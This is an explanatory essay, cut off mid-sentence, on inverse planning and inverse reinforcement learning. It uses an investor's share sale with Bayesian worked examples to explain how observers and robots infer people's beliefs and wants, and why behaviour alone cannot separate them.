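# Inferring the beliefs behind apparently irrational actions, and building the inference into robots' models of people

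## Explaining an action by the beliefs that would make it sensible

An investor sells her shares while the market is falling. An observer who expects prices to recover within the year calls the sale an irrational waste of money because he judges it by his own forecast. If she expects prices to keep falling, selling now and holding cash is what a sensible person with ordinary aims would do.

Cognitive scientists and roboticists have built a method on this everyday thought. It is called inverse planning because it reverses ordinary planning, which goes from what a person believes and wants to what she does. An observer, human or machine, infers a person's beliefs and aims by asking which ones would have produced her actions. A robot that has to predict people, help them or learn from them needs some account of why they act as they do, and an account that leaves out their beliefs will fail wherever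 those beliefs differ from the robot's own information.

The sale has at least three possible explanations. She may have meant to sell ten shares and typed a hundred by mistake. She may have a want that the observer overlooked, such as needing a deposit for a house next week, or disliking swings in her savings so much that she will pay to avoid them. Or she may expect prices to fall further. Each explanation fits the trade, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do next. Someone who mistyped an order will probably buy the shares back at once. Someone who needs a deposit would have sold in a rising market too. Someone who expects further falls will stay out, ignore a friend's tip to buy, and perhaps return when prices are lower.

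### Beliefs and wants together

It takes both a forecast and a wish to keep one's savings to make someone sell. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) built his account of action around this pairing of belief and desire in a 1963 essay. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains that, for Davidson, the primary reason for an action always consists of a "pro-attitude" and a belief that stand in the right relation. A pro-attitude is any favourable disposition towards a kind of action, from a passing urge to a sense of duty. For example, a person who flips a light switch has a pro-attitude towards lighting the room and believes that flipping this switch will light it.

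The investor's sale also depends on a want and a belief. She wants to preserve her savings, and she believes that selling will preserve them. If she had the same want but shared the observer's forecast, she would keep her shares. If she also needed cash urgently, she would sell despite that forecast. An observer must therefore assume something about her wants to infer her beliefs from the sale, and something about her beliefs to infer her wants.

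She may also have had a reason to sell that was not the reason she sold. She might have expected further falls and also needed a deposit, but sold only because of the deposit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents his view that reasons explain actions by causing them, which distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the others she had. A belief that would make the sale sensible is therefore only a possible explanation. Showing that it led her to sell takes further evidence, such as what she had read that morning or what she did with the money, especially since an inventive observer could find a belief to fit almost any action.

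### Practical and epistemic rationality

Calling the investor "irrational" can mean that she chose badly given what she believed, or that she should not have believed it. Practical rationality is choosing what best serves one's aims, given one's beliefs. An investor who expects a crash, wants to keep her money and does nothing is practically irrational. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence one has. An investor who expects a crash because of a dream is epistemically irrational, even if her trades fit her forecast perfectly.

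A person's belief can fit her evidence even if her action doesn't fit the belief, and the reverse is also possible. Neither standard requires the belief to be true. Suppose a newspaper with a good record reports that a large bank is about to fail, an investor sells, and the report turns out to be wrong. Her belief was false and she lost money on the sale, but the belief fitted her evidence and the sale fitted the belief. An observer who sees prices recover can conclude that she was mistaken, but can't conclude from this that she was unreasonable.

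In its simplest form, inverse planning assumes practical rationality, meaning that people act sensibly given their beliefs and goals. It does not assume epistemic rationality, meaning that their beliefs fit the evidence. A critic may object that this only moves the irrationality from the action to the belief. The sale now looks sensible, but only because the observer attributes to the seller a forecast that no good evidence supports, so the seller is as unreasonable as before.

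In some cases the critic is right, and an observer who stops at "she expected further falls" still has to explain why she expected them. In others there is no irrationality to move from the action to the belief, because the seller knew something the observer did not, or had good evidence that happened to mislead her. Even when the belief is unreasonable, it helps to know that the fault lies there, because her forecast affects much else that she does with money. The observer can use it to predict that she will shift her pension out of shares and warn her brother against buying, neither of which follows from judging her irrational in general.

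He also gets a better idea of what she wants. If he assumes that she shares his forecast, the sale looks like indifference to money or even a preference for having less of it, and a financial adviser who accepted that reading would help her lose more. The right remedy also depends on why she sold. Figures on past recoveries might change a forecast, but they would not help someone who mistyped an order, who needs a screen that asks her to confirm it, and someone who sold to buy a house needs no remedy. So the objection is correct about blame when the belief is unreasonable, but explaining the sale by her belief still improves prediction and assistance.

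### What robots' models of people take for granted

Roboticists describe the same situation in more exact terms. A reward (R), which economists call utility, is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The dynamics (T) are the rules for how actions change the situation, such as how far a car turns when the driver moves the wheel, or how an investor's wealth changes when she sells and prices then move. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, "usually hold, but sell most of the time after a bad week" is a rough policy.

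An observer sees a person's actions, which are samples of her policy. He does not see the reward or her internal model, the dynamics she has in mind, which may differ from the real T. The investor's internal model might contain the rule that a falling market keeps falling. She might also hold a false belief, which here means a mistake about the present state of the world. For instance, she might think that a company has lost a contract it has kept. Someone can hold a false belief even if her internal model is perfectly accurate.

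The most common way to work back from behaviour in robotics has been inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from what a person does, usually assuming that the person's beliefs are correct. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, gave an informal history of it in *Anca Dragan*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Someone drives a car or shows how she likes her house cleaned, and the robot's software looks for the reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. The robot can use the result to decide what to do for her and to help predict what she will do next, since people mostly act to achieve something. Dragan regards these two uses as closely related.

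The earliest of these models assumed perfect optimality, meaning that whatever a person does is the best available way to get what she wants. Dragan traced this assumption to 1940s economics, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described people as maximising utility. In the late 1950s the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard allowed for noise, so that people choose better options more often, but not always. Roboticists adopted a version of this called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality.

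The Boltzmann form makes better actions exponentially more likely, which is steeper than in Dragan's spoken summary, where she described the probability of a choice as proportional to its utility. Each equal step in value multiplies the odds of choosing an action by the same factor, so small mistakes are common and serious ones rare. A single number, the rationality coefficient β, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches perfect optimality. Allowing for mistakes also means that a single blunder only makes the person's true reward seem less likely. A model that assumed perfect optimality would rule that reward out, since no optimal agent with that reward would have blundered.

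A noisily rational model allows for errors in choosing but not for differences in belief. Suppose the observer uses such a model and assumes that the investor shares his forecast of a recovery. The model allows for a few mistakes that lose little money, so it can account for one small sale. To account for large sales week after week, he can lower β until her trades look nearly random, or change R until she seems hardly to care about money. Either change makes the model fit her trades better but misdescribes her, because she has been pursuing an ordinary aim quite reliably, based on a gloomy forecast.

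Dragan said in the interview that noisy models had brought some success, but that her field had begun to face tasks where they were not enough. People's inputs are "all over the place", for example, when a patient steers a wheelchair-mounted robot arm or a player tries to land a spacecraft in a video game. Behavioural economics has collected evidence since the 1970s that people depart from rational choice, but it seemed to give roboticists little to build on, and Dragan admitted that on some days she wanted to change jobs.

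She proposed giving people "a bit the benefit of the doubt" by treating them as relatively rational "but just under different assumptions about the world". She saw the problem as an assumption that usually goes unstated. When roboticists call a person rational, they tend to mean rational under the same assumptions and constraints as the robot: the person knows the state of the world that the robot's software has estimated, expects actions to have the effects specified in the robot's dynamics, and plans as far ahead as the robot does. Without that assumption, behaviour that looked erratic may make sense given the person's different beliefs about the situation.

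Dragan described the resulting research programme as taking the Bellman update and breaking it "in all sorts of ways". The Bellman update is the standard step by which planning software computes the value of an action, from the reward it brings now and the value of the situation it leads to. Researchers can replace each part of this calculation with the person's own version. She may have to estimate her situation because she cannot see it, or she may expect the wrong effects from her actions. She may also not yet know her own reward. For example, a Netflix viewer may pick a film while still finding out what she likes, and it would be a mistake to record her choice as a settled preference. The proposal therefore covers more than belief, although belief is the part relevant to the investor.

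Either the observer or the person being observed may be the one missing information. With the spacecraft, the software understands the physics better than the player does. In other settings, Dragan pointed out, people often know a good deal that robots do not, and then what a robot's model treats as an error is a gap in the robot's information. Similarly, the investor's sale gives an observer some evidence about her and, if she tends to be well informed, some evidence about the market.

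Dragan had modest evidence for the idea. Her group had estimated how players of the landing game seemed to think its physics worked, and used the estimate to correct their commands. Players who had mostly crashed began to land. She called this "not conclusive in any way", but saw it as evidence that roboticists may underestimate people when they dismiss them as noisy. She also asked what she could know that fifty years of behavioural economics had not worked out, then added that her idea and that field might not conflict. Her caution seems fair given the evidence in 2020. The result came from one game, where it was easy to suspect that players misunderstood the physics, so it does not show how much of human error in general comes from mistaken beliefs.

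### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language had faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked how anyone could come to understand a completely unknown language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a field linguist who hears a speaker call "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. She tentatively translates it as "Lo, a rabbit!" because that is what she would have been inclined to say. Davidson took up the thought experiment in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). His interpreter starts without a dictionary or any knowledge of what the speaker thinks.

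A speaker accepts a sentence as true because of both what it means and what she believes. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", and the interpreter observes only the combined result. His example is a companion who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The companion may have mistaken one boat for the other. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, it is more plausible that he saw the boat correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently. Similarly, the sale of shares results from the seller's beliefs and wants. In both cases, an observer who holds one hidden factor fixed can infer the other from the visible act.

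Davidson's solution was to hold belief roughly fixed by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, which is called the principle of charity. The term comes from Neil Wilson, who in 1959 considered a man who makes five statements about "Caesar", among them that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule was to take "Caesar" to refer to whichever individual makes the most statements true. That individual is Julius Caesar, so the statement about the marriage is a mistake. Quine wanted the principle for translation, and Lander University's reference entry on charity cites his maxim that startlingly false assertions are likely to result from hidden differences of language.

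Davidson argued that understanding anyone requires charity. When a speaker holds a sentence true, the interpreter assigns it truth conditions that are in fact met, "in our own opinion". Davidson wrote that "charity is forced on us". Without a large background of agreement, the interpreter could not identify any belief as being about boats or rabbits, and so could not find the speaker wrong about them either. The argument concerns beliefs taken as a whole, so it does not show that a particular forecast is true or a particular sale well judged.

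Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this rule, the interpreter assumes that the other person's beliefs and desires connect with each other and with the world in much the way her own do. She should attribute the attitudes she supposes she would have in that person's circumstances. If those circumstances would have led anyone into error, she should attribute that error to the person.

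The investor and the observer can expect different things because they have seen different news. Suppose the government announced a rescue of the banks at six in the morning. The observer read about it at breakfast and expects a recovery. The investor has been on a night shift and last saw the news at midnight, when everything pointed to further losses. At seven she says, "This has a long way to go yet," and sells.

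An observer who understood charity simply as a rule to maximise agreement would look for an interpretation on which she, like him, thinks the fall is over. Perhaps "this" refers to the recovery, and she is selling because she needs cash. This interpretation keeps her beliefs true, but he has to invent a want for which he has no evidence. Under the principle of humanity, he asks what he would have believed at seven o'clock with only the midnight news to go on. He would have expected further falls. So he attributes that false belief to her, together with the ordinary wish to keep her savings, and both her remark and her sale make sense as they stand.

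Davidson's version of charity is closer to Grandy's than the contrast suggests. He asked interpreters to optimise agreement subject to simplicity, hunches about social conditioning and their knowledge of "explicable error", and a night shift is a very good explanation for an error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls it misleading to read him as a champion of maximum agreement. On its account, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in his position, but attributes beliefs she thinks are false whenever her knowledge of him makes this more reasonable. Grandy's complaint therefore applies mainly to the cruder rule of maximising agreement. The two still differ in emphasis. Davidson starts from agreement and needs an explanation for any error, whereas under Grandy's principle of humanity an explicable error is as good an attribution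 as a shared truth.

The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning resembles the cruder kind of charity. It treats the person as right about the world in every respect, meaning that she agrees with the robot's model, and uses her wants to explain whatever those beliefs don't. Dragan's proposal moves towards the principle of humanity. The comparison has limits, because Davidson was arguing about what it takes to have beliefs at all, while Dragan was making an empirical bet about which models will fit human behaviour. Davidson's argument therefore can't establish that Dragan's bet is correct.

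The principle of humanity also limits which beliefs an observer can attribute to someone. Suppose the investor had read the same announcement at breakfast, and nothing in her history or her other reading accounts for her pessimism. The observer would not have expected further falls in her place, so the principle gives him no reason to think she did. He should return to the other explanations, the slip and the house deposit, or find out what he has missed about her circumstances. A human observer does much of this by imagining himself in her position. A robot has no human reactions to draw on, so its designers have to specify what people in a given position can see, what they are likely to conclude from it, and how often they get it wrong.

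## How an observer calculates the beliefs behind a sale

An observer can calculate how likely it is that a sale came from a gloomy forecast or from a need for cash. He first works out how probable a sale would be for a person with given beliefs and wants. Then he uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how probable those beliefs and wants are given the sale. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call the model used in the first step a forward model and the one used in the second an inverse model. The inverse model is built on the forward model, so if the observer is wrong about how people choose, he will also be wrong about what they think.

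### From beliefs and wants to the chance of a sale

The example that follows is invented, and so are all its numbers. An investor can sell her shares today or hold them. Let m be the return, in percentage points, that she expects from holding, and let c be the value to her of having cash now, on the same scale. If c is 6, cash today is worth as much to her as a 6 per cent return. Holding is therefore worth m and selling is worth c. Noisy rationality makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of β times its value, which gives

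P(sell) = exp(βc) / (exp(βc) + exp(βm)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(m − c))).

The example sets the rationality coefficient β to 1. An investor who values the two options equally then sells half the time, and each point added to the value of selling multiplies the odds of a sale by about 2.7.

The observer considers three kinds of investor. The prior is the probability he gives to each before he sees any trade.

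| Hypothesis | m | c | Prior | P(sell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.269 |
| Pessimist | −5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.993 |
| Needs cash | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.993 |

The pessimist and the investor who needs cash are equally likely to sell because the formula contains only the difference m − c, which is −5 for both.

The optimist sells more than a quarter of the time, even though holding is better for her by one point. Some of those sales may be mistakes, and others may have good reasons that the observer can't see, such as a tax deadline. Economists have long preferred the second explanation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists assume the person sees more of her situation than the observer does, so a choice that is optimal for her looks random to him. They also show that this assumption, with a suitable distribution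 for the hidden factors, leads to the same formula that machine-learning researchers use. The observer can therefore use the formula without deciding how much of the apparent randomness is error.

The exact shape of the formula is partly a convention here. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from a few conditions on choice. The main one is that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. With three or more options, the exponential form is the only one that meets this condition and also makes better options more likely. With only two options, as here, any rising function of the difference in value would do both. A different curve would change the figures 0.269 and 0.993, but it would still give the pessimist and the investor who needs cash the same chance of selling.

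The same condition causes trouble when some options are near-duplicates. If the observer lists "sell by app" and "sell by telephone" as separate options, the formula raises the optimist's chance of selling from 0.27 to 0.42, although nothing about her has changed. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the ten paraphrases together about 91 per cent of the probability. The probabilities are therefore meaningful only if the designer first decides what counts as one action.

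Pitis also points out that an observer can infer from choices only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Doubling every value in the table and halving β would leave all the probabilities the same. Setting β to 1 is therefore a claim about the investor only because the example measures value in percentage points.

### From a sale back to beliefs and wants

Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis, its posterior, is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis. After one sale, this product is 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.215 for the optimist, and 0.1 × 0.993 = 0.099 each for the pessimist and the investor who needs cash. The products add up to 0.414, which was the observer's probability of a sale before seeing it. Dividing each product by 0.414 gives posteriors of about 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. A pessimist is nearly four times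 as likely to sell as an optimist, but the observer's prior for an optimist was eight times as high, so the optimist is still the most likely explanation.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A model that combined noisy planning with Bayes' rule predicted their ratings closely. For example, when the alien went round a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants thought the alien was less likely to be heading for the goal that was closer through the gap.

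Those aliens could see the whole maze, so the researchers assumed the aliens' beliefs matched the facts and left inferences about beliefs to later work. In the stock example, each hypothesis includes a belief, in the form of a forecast, as well as a desire. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) supports treating beliefs and desires together, since its single model structure accounted for people's inferences about both.

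If the investor sells again and the two sales are independent, the observer multiplies by the same probabilities a second time. The posteriors become 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39, so the investor is no longer most likely to be the optimist. If a broker had split one order into two, the second sale would add no evidence and the posteriors would stay at 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. The investor may also learn something between the sales. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimates of what her actions are worth improve with experience. The observer could not use the same selling probability each time for such a person.

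After ten independent sales, the observer could practically rule out the optimist, but the pessimist and the investor who needs cash would each have a probability of almost exactly 0.5. Every sale multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value. Even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one explanation, a problem called a failure of identification.

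The observer can predict whether she will sell again in the same circumstances without breaking the tie. He averages the probability of a sale under each explanation, weighted by that explanation's posterior probability, as Baker and colleagues did to predict an alien's next route. After two sales, this gives a 0.83 chance of a third, however he divides the remaining probability between the two tied explanations. He needs to break the tie to predict what she will do in new circumstances, or to help her.

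### Breaking the tie with a loan

Suppose a bank offers the investor a free loan against her shares, so she can have cash today without selling. Having cash then adds c to the value of both holding and selling, so c cancels out and only her forecast matters. The investor who needs cash expects a return of 1 per cent from holding, just as the optimist does, and her chance of selling falls to 0.269. The pessimist's chance stays at 0.993 because she was not selling for the cash.

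If the investor sells anyway, the observer updates his posteriors from the first two sales to about 0.11 for the optimist, 0.70 for the pessimist and 0.19 for the investor who needs cash. If she keeps her shares, he updates them to 0.37, 0.01 and 0.63 instead. He therefore learns from the offer whichever way she responds, whereas a third ordinary sale would not have broken the tie.

Baker and colleagues found that people use this kind of evidence too. A walker who makes a detour on the way home from work might want something from a shop on that route, or might just be wandering. If she also passes the shop when she starts from the doctor's surgery, wanting something from it becomes a much better explanation. In another experiment, 23 participants watched an alien reach its goal from several starting points and predicted its path from a new one. In cross-validation, their predictions had a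 correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for a stop along the way, compared with −0.03 for a model with only a final goal.

The loan distinguishes the explanations only if the investor values borrowed cash and cash from a sale equally. Someone who needs a deposit but hates debt would refuse the loan and sell, and the observer would mistake her for a pessimist. He could avoid this by adding a debt-averse investor to his list, but he would then need more evidence to distinguish her from the pessimist.

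### What new information would change

A pessimist and an investor who needs cash respond differently when the observer tries to change their minds. Suppose he shows both of them figures on past recoveries, and the pessimist comes to expect a return of 1 per cent. Her chance of selling drops from 0.993 to 0.269. The investor who needs cash already expected 1 per cent, so her chance of selling stays at 0.993.

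| Chance of selling | Ordinary choice | With a free loan | After persuasive figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Pessimist | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.269 |
| Needs cash | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.993 |

Suppose the investor has sold despite the loan, and the offer has since expired. The observer's posteriors of 0.11, 0.70 and 0.19 imply a 0.91 chance that she will sell again at the next opportunity. If he expects the figures to persuade a pessimist, showing them to her should cut that chance to about 0.41. He can calculate this because his model separates her forecast from what she wants, so he can change m without changing c. Someone who had only counted her past sales could not calculate this effect.

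In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built this separation into a neural network. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs separately, partly by comparing recent trips with older ones. For instance, if a pedestrian has stopped going to a favourite place, that suggests she thinks it is closed. The network then predicts her destination from those estimates and her current path. When the researchers edited the estimated belief to mark a place as closed, the network predicted a lower probability that she would go there, "though in a complex way". They had trained the network on the simulated pedestrians' actual beliefs, which nobody has for real people. The experiment supports keeping beliefs and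 preferences separate, but it does not show whether a network could learn to do so from ordinary human data.

### A robot that leaves out the pessimist

Suppose a robot adviser expects a return of 1 per cent and its designers assume that every investor shares this forecast. Its list of explanations contains only the optimist and the investor who needs cash, with priors of 0.89 and 0.11 after rescaling. The real investor is a pessimist. The robot's probability that she needs cash is 0.32 after one sale, 0.63 after two and 0.86 after three. An observer with the full list would put it at 0.46 after three sales. The robot is much more confident on the same evidence because its designers removed the correct explanation, and the probability that explanation would have received went to the next best one.

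The robot would then offer her a loan rather than show her the recovery figures, because it assumes that she already agrees with them. When she sells anyway, the robot learns nothing about which hypothesis is right, because an optimist and an investor who needs cash are equally likely to sell once they have the loan. If the robot's hypotheses had included the pessimist, the same sale would have been the most useful evidence so far.

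This is misspecification, the use of a model that leaves out or misstates how a person decides. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed that robots detect it by estimating β together with the person's aims, instead of fixing β in advance. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but staying close to the table is not on the robot's list of possible aims. The pushes look inefficient under every aim on the list, so the estimate of β is low for all of them. The robot can take this as a sign that it doesn't understand the person, and learn less from the pushes.

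The stock example shows when this warning would come. If the investor sells four times despite having the loan, the probability of those sales under either of the robot's hypotheses is 0.269 to the fourth power, or about 0.005. For an investor who tosses a coin (β = 0), it is 0.063, about twelve times as high. The robot's estimate of β would fall, and its designers would have reason to look for a missing hypothesis. But before anyone offers the loan, a need for cash explains her sales almost perfectly, so β stays high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis, and that it then needs many more, and more varied, observations before the mistake shows. They tested the method only on arm movements with a few possible aims.

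### Priors, β and the list of hypotheses

The observer could protect himself by making his list longer, but the amount of calculation soon becomes a problem. He can check everything on a short list. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), for example, an observer in a game has to work out which wizard holds an amulet, and the software evaluates every combination of goal and belief. Outside such games, the possible beliefs are endless, and each one requires its own forward calculation of what a person who held it would do. *MindZero* (2026) gives these two difficulties as the reason for training a language model to propose likely mental states and their probabilities directly.

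Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, kept the Bayesian calculation but had a language model write the list, so designers don't have to write each one by hand. Their system starts with a small set of mental variables, such as goals, and adds others, such as beliefs, when the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation. But certainty is a poor guide in a case like the investor's. After three sales, a system that ignored her forecast would be 86 per cent confident that she needs cash. Including her forecast would lower that to 46 per cent, so a rule that adds variables only when they increase certainty would leave it out.

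A longer list also brings in explanations that fit too well. The observer could suppose that the investor wants to sell on the exact days on which she sold. That hypothesis makes every sale certain, but the pessimist would make three sales with probability 0.98, so the sales barely favor the tailor-made explanation over pessimism, and it stays about as unlikely as it was at the start. Baker and colleagues make the same point about imagined errands, which could explain any wandering path. Bayes' rule keeps such explanations improbable only if the observer gives them low priors.

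The priors matter most when the evidence fits each explanation equally well. If the observer thought that a need for cash was three times as common as a gloomy forecast, the ratio would remain three to one after any number of ordinary sales. When the evidence favors one explanation, enough of it will outweigh any prior above zero. No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, which is why leaving the pessimist off the list was such a serious mistake.

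Changing β can reverse the conclusion even if the priors and the list stay the same. Suppose the observer thinks the investor is more erratic and sets β to 0.2. The optimist's chance of selling rises to 0.45, and the pessimist's falls to 0.73. After the same two ordinary sales and the sale despite the loan, the posteriors are 0.54 for the optimist, 0.29 for the pessimist and 0.18 for the investor who needs cash, compared with 0.11, 0.70 and 0.19 when β was 1. The observer now thinks the investor probably shares his forecast and chose badly. With β at 5, a single sale would have cut the optimist's probability from 0.8 to below 0.03.

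Most Bayesian methods for inferring rewards still require their designers to choose β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with how reliable each choice is likely to be, so that a sale made in a panic would count for less than one made after a week's thought. The observer can also estimate β from choices whose motives he already knows. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier research that did this with tasks in which the researchers knew people's goals. To do the same for the investor, the observer would need a record of trades she made after telling him her forecast, at times when he knew she didn't need cash.

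## Why behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from wants

Choices alone don't distinguish the pessimist from the investor who needs cash, and this problem is general to choice data. Rawat and Rust describe a person's policy as a function of three inputs: her reward R, the dynamics she believes in, and her discount factor γ, which is the weight she gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones. To recover her beliefs and wants, an observer would have to work backwards from her policy to these inputs. Economists and computer scientists showed between 1993 and 2002 that this is impossible without further restrictions.

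### More unknowns than observations

Suppose the market is either calm or falling, and the investor can hold or sell in each case. Her policy consists of two numbers, her chance of selling in a calm market and her chance of selling in a falling one. To explain them, the observer needs her discount factor and, for each of the four combinations of market and action, her reward and how likely she thinks the market is to be falling next. That makes nine unknowns, and he can't work them out from two numbers.

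Her policy does reveal how much better one action seems to her than another. Let Q(s, a) be the value she places on taking action a in situation s, including everything she expects to follow from it, and let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes it. Under noisy rationality,

log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

The observer can therefore calculate the difference between two action values, in units set by β, but not the values themselves, because adding the same amount to both wouldn't change her choices.

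Even if the observer knew her action values, he could not tell how much of each came from her beliefs and how much from her rewards. Each value is an immediate reward plus γ times the value she expects her next situation to have. Suppose γ is 0.9, and next month will be worth 10 to her if the market is calm and 0 if it is falling. If she puts the chance of a further fall at 80 per cent, the future part of the value of holding is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If she puts it at 30 per cent, the future part is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. An optimist therefore values holding as much as a pessimist does if her immediate reward for it is 4.5 lower. The observer can make the same correction for every action in every situation, so whatever forecast he attributes to her, some reward function will reproduce her behaviour exactly.

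Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded sequences of situations and actions, without modelling the dynamics, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly make the same assumption.

Even if the observer assumes that the investor has rational expectations, her behaviour does not determine her reward. The observer could, for instance, take the logarithm of each choice probability as her reward for that action. This fits her behaviour perfectly, but it mixes what she wants with what she expects to happen later. If the government then guaranteed share prices, the observer would still predict that she would sell as often as before. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose software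 learns its rewards from city traffic. If those rewards partly reflect how city traffic moves, the car may drive badly in the countryside.

A common remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for abandoning a story to zero, because a reader who leaves gets nothing more from it. For the investor, the equivalent assumption would be that the market no longer affects her once she has sold everything, which is wrong if she keeps checking prices and regretting the sale. The mistake would not be detectable from her past choices, because the model would fit them as well as one with the correct reward.

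Another remedy is to observe the same person under two sets of dynamics that are different enough. This can determine her rewards up to a constant, but only if the observer knows what she believes in both settings. An investor, for example, may not notice that the market has changed. The observer doesn't always need to identify a single reward function, though. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

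### When money is worth more in some outcomes than in others

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of subjective probability, inferred a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. This seems a cleaner measure of belief than sales of shares, but it requires money to be worth the same to her however the bet turns out.

Suppose the investor works for a stockbroker and would lose her job in a crash. An extra pound would then be worth three times as much to her as in normal times. She thinks the chance of a crash is one in four. Weighting the probability of each outcome by the value of a pound gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for a crash and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for no crash. She is therefore equally willing to bet on either outcome, just like someone with a safe job who thinks the chance of a crash is one in two. An observer who saw only her bets would conclude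 that she thinks a crash is twice as likely as she really does.

Economists call this state-dependent utility. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year, and she would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. Her bets on his recovery therefore make her look more hopeful than she is. The example is adapted from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which Savage admitted that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until someone found a better approach.

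Some theorists have replied that this is not a problem, because an observer can predict further bets without separating the bettor's beliefs from their wants. Tsakas answers that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting bets. Someone who consults a property expert about future house prices, for example, wants to use the expert's forecast and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

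His solution is to have the person bet on something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he is equally likely to receive the drug or a placebo. Once it is settled whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs without distortion. The experimenter asks her to bet on the placebo twice, once supposing that her husband has recovered and once supposing that he has not.

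Suppose these bets show that she would give the placebo a probability of 0.2 if he had recovered and 0.6 if he had not. Let μ be her probability that he recovers on the placebo, and ν her probability that he recovers on the drug. Because he is equally likely to receive either, Bayes' rule gives

μ / (μ + ν) = 0.2 and (1 − μ) / ((1 − μ) + (1 − ν)) = 0.6.

The only solution is μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.4. The placebo has no effect on his illness, so 0.1 is also the probability she gave to his recovery before anyone mentioned a trial.

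If there is no trial, the observer can use a forecast of doubtful reliability as the proxy. He could tell the investor that an analyst who is equally likely to be an expert or a random guesser has predicted a crash. He would then ask her to bet on whether the analyst is an expert, first supposing that the crash comes, then supposing that it does not.

Tsakas acknowledges that his method also rests on an untestable assumption, that the person has no stake in the proxy once the outcome is known. A wife who worried about the drug's side effects would have such a stake. But the experimenter can choose the proxy after learning what the person cares about, so this assumption is easier to defend than the claim that a pound is always worth the same to her. The basic method also requires her to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although an experimenter with extra data could correct for other ways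 of updating. A robot couldn't use the method just by watching someone, because it depends on offering her these conditional bets.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

So far, we have assumed that the person chooses reasonably well given her beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes her false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. They also assume the observer knows her policy and environment perfectly, so watching her can teach him nothing more.

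Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. A robot that relied on behaviour alone would therefore have no protection against serious mistakes. Whatever it did, some reward function would fit the evidence and make its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have achieved) at least half the worst possible.

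Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the investor, they are:

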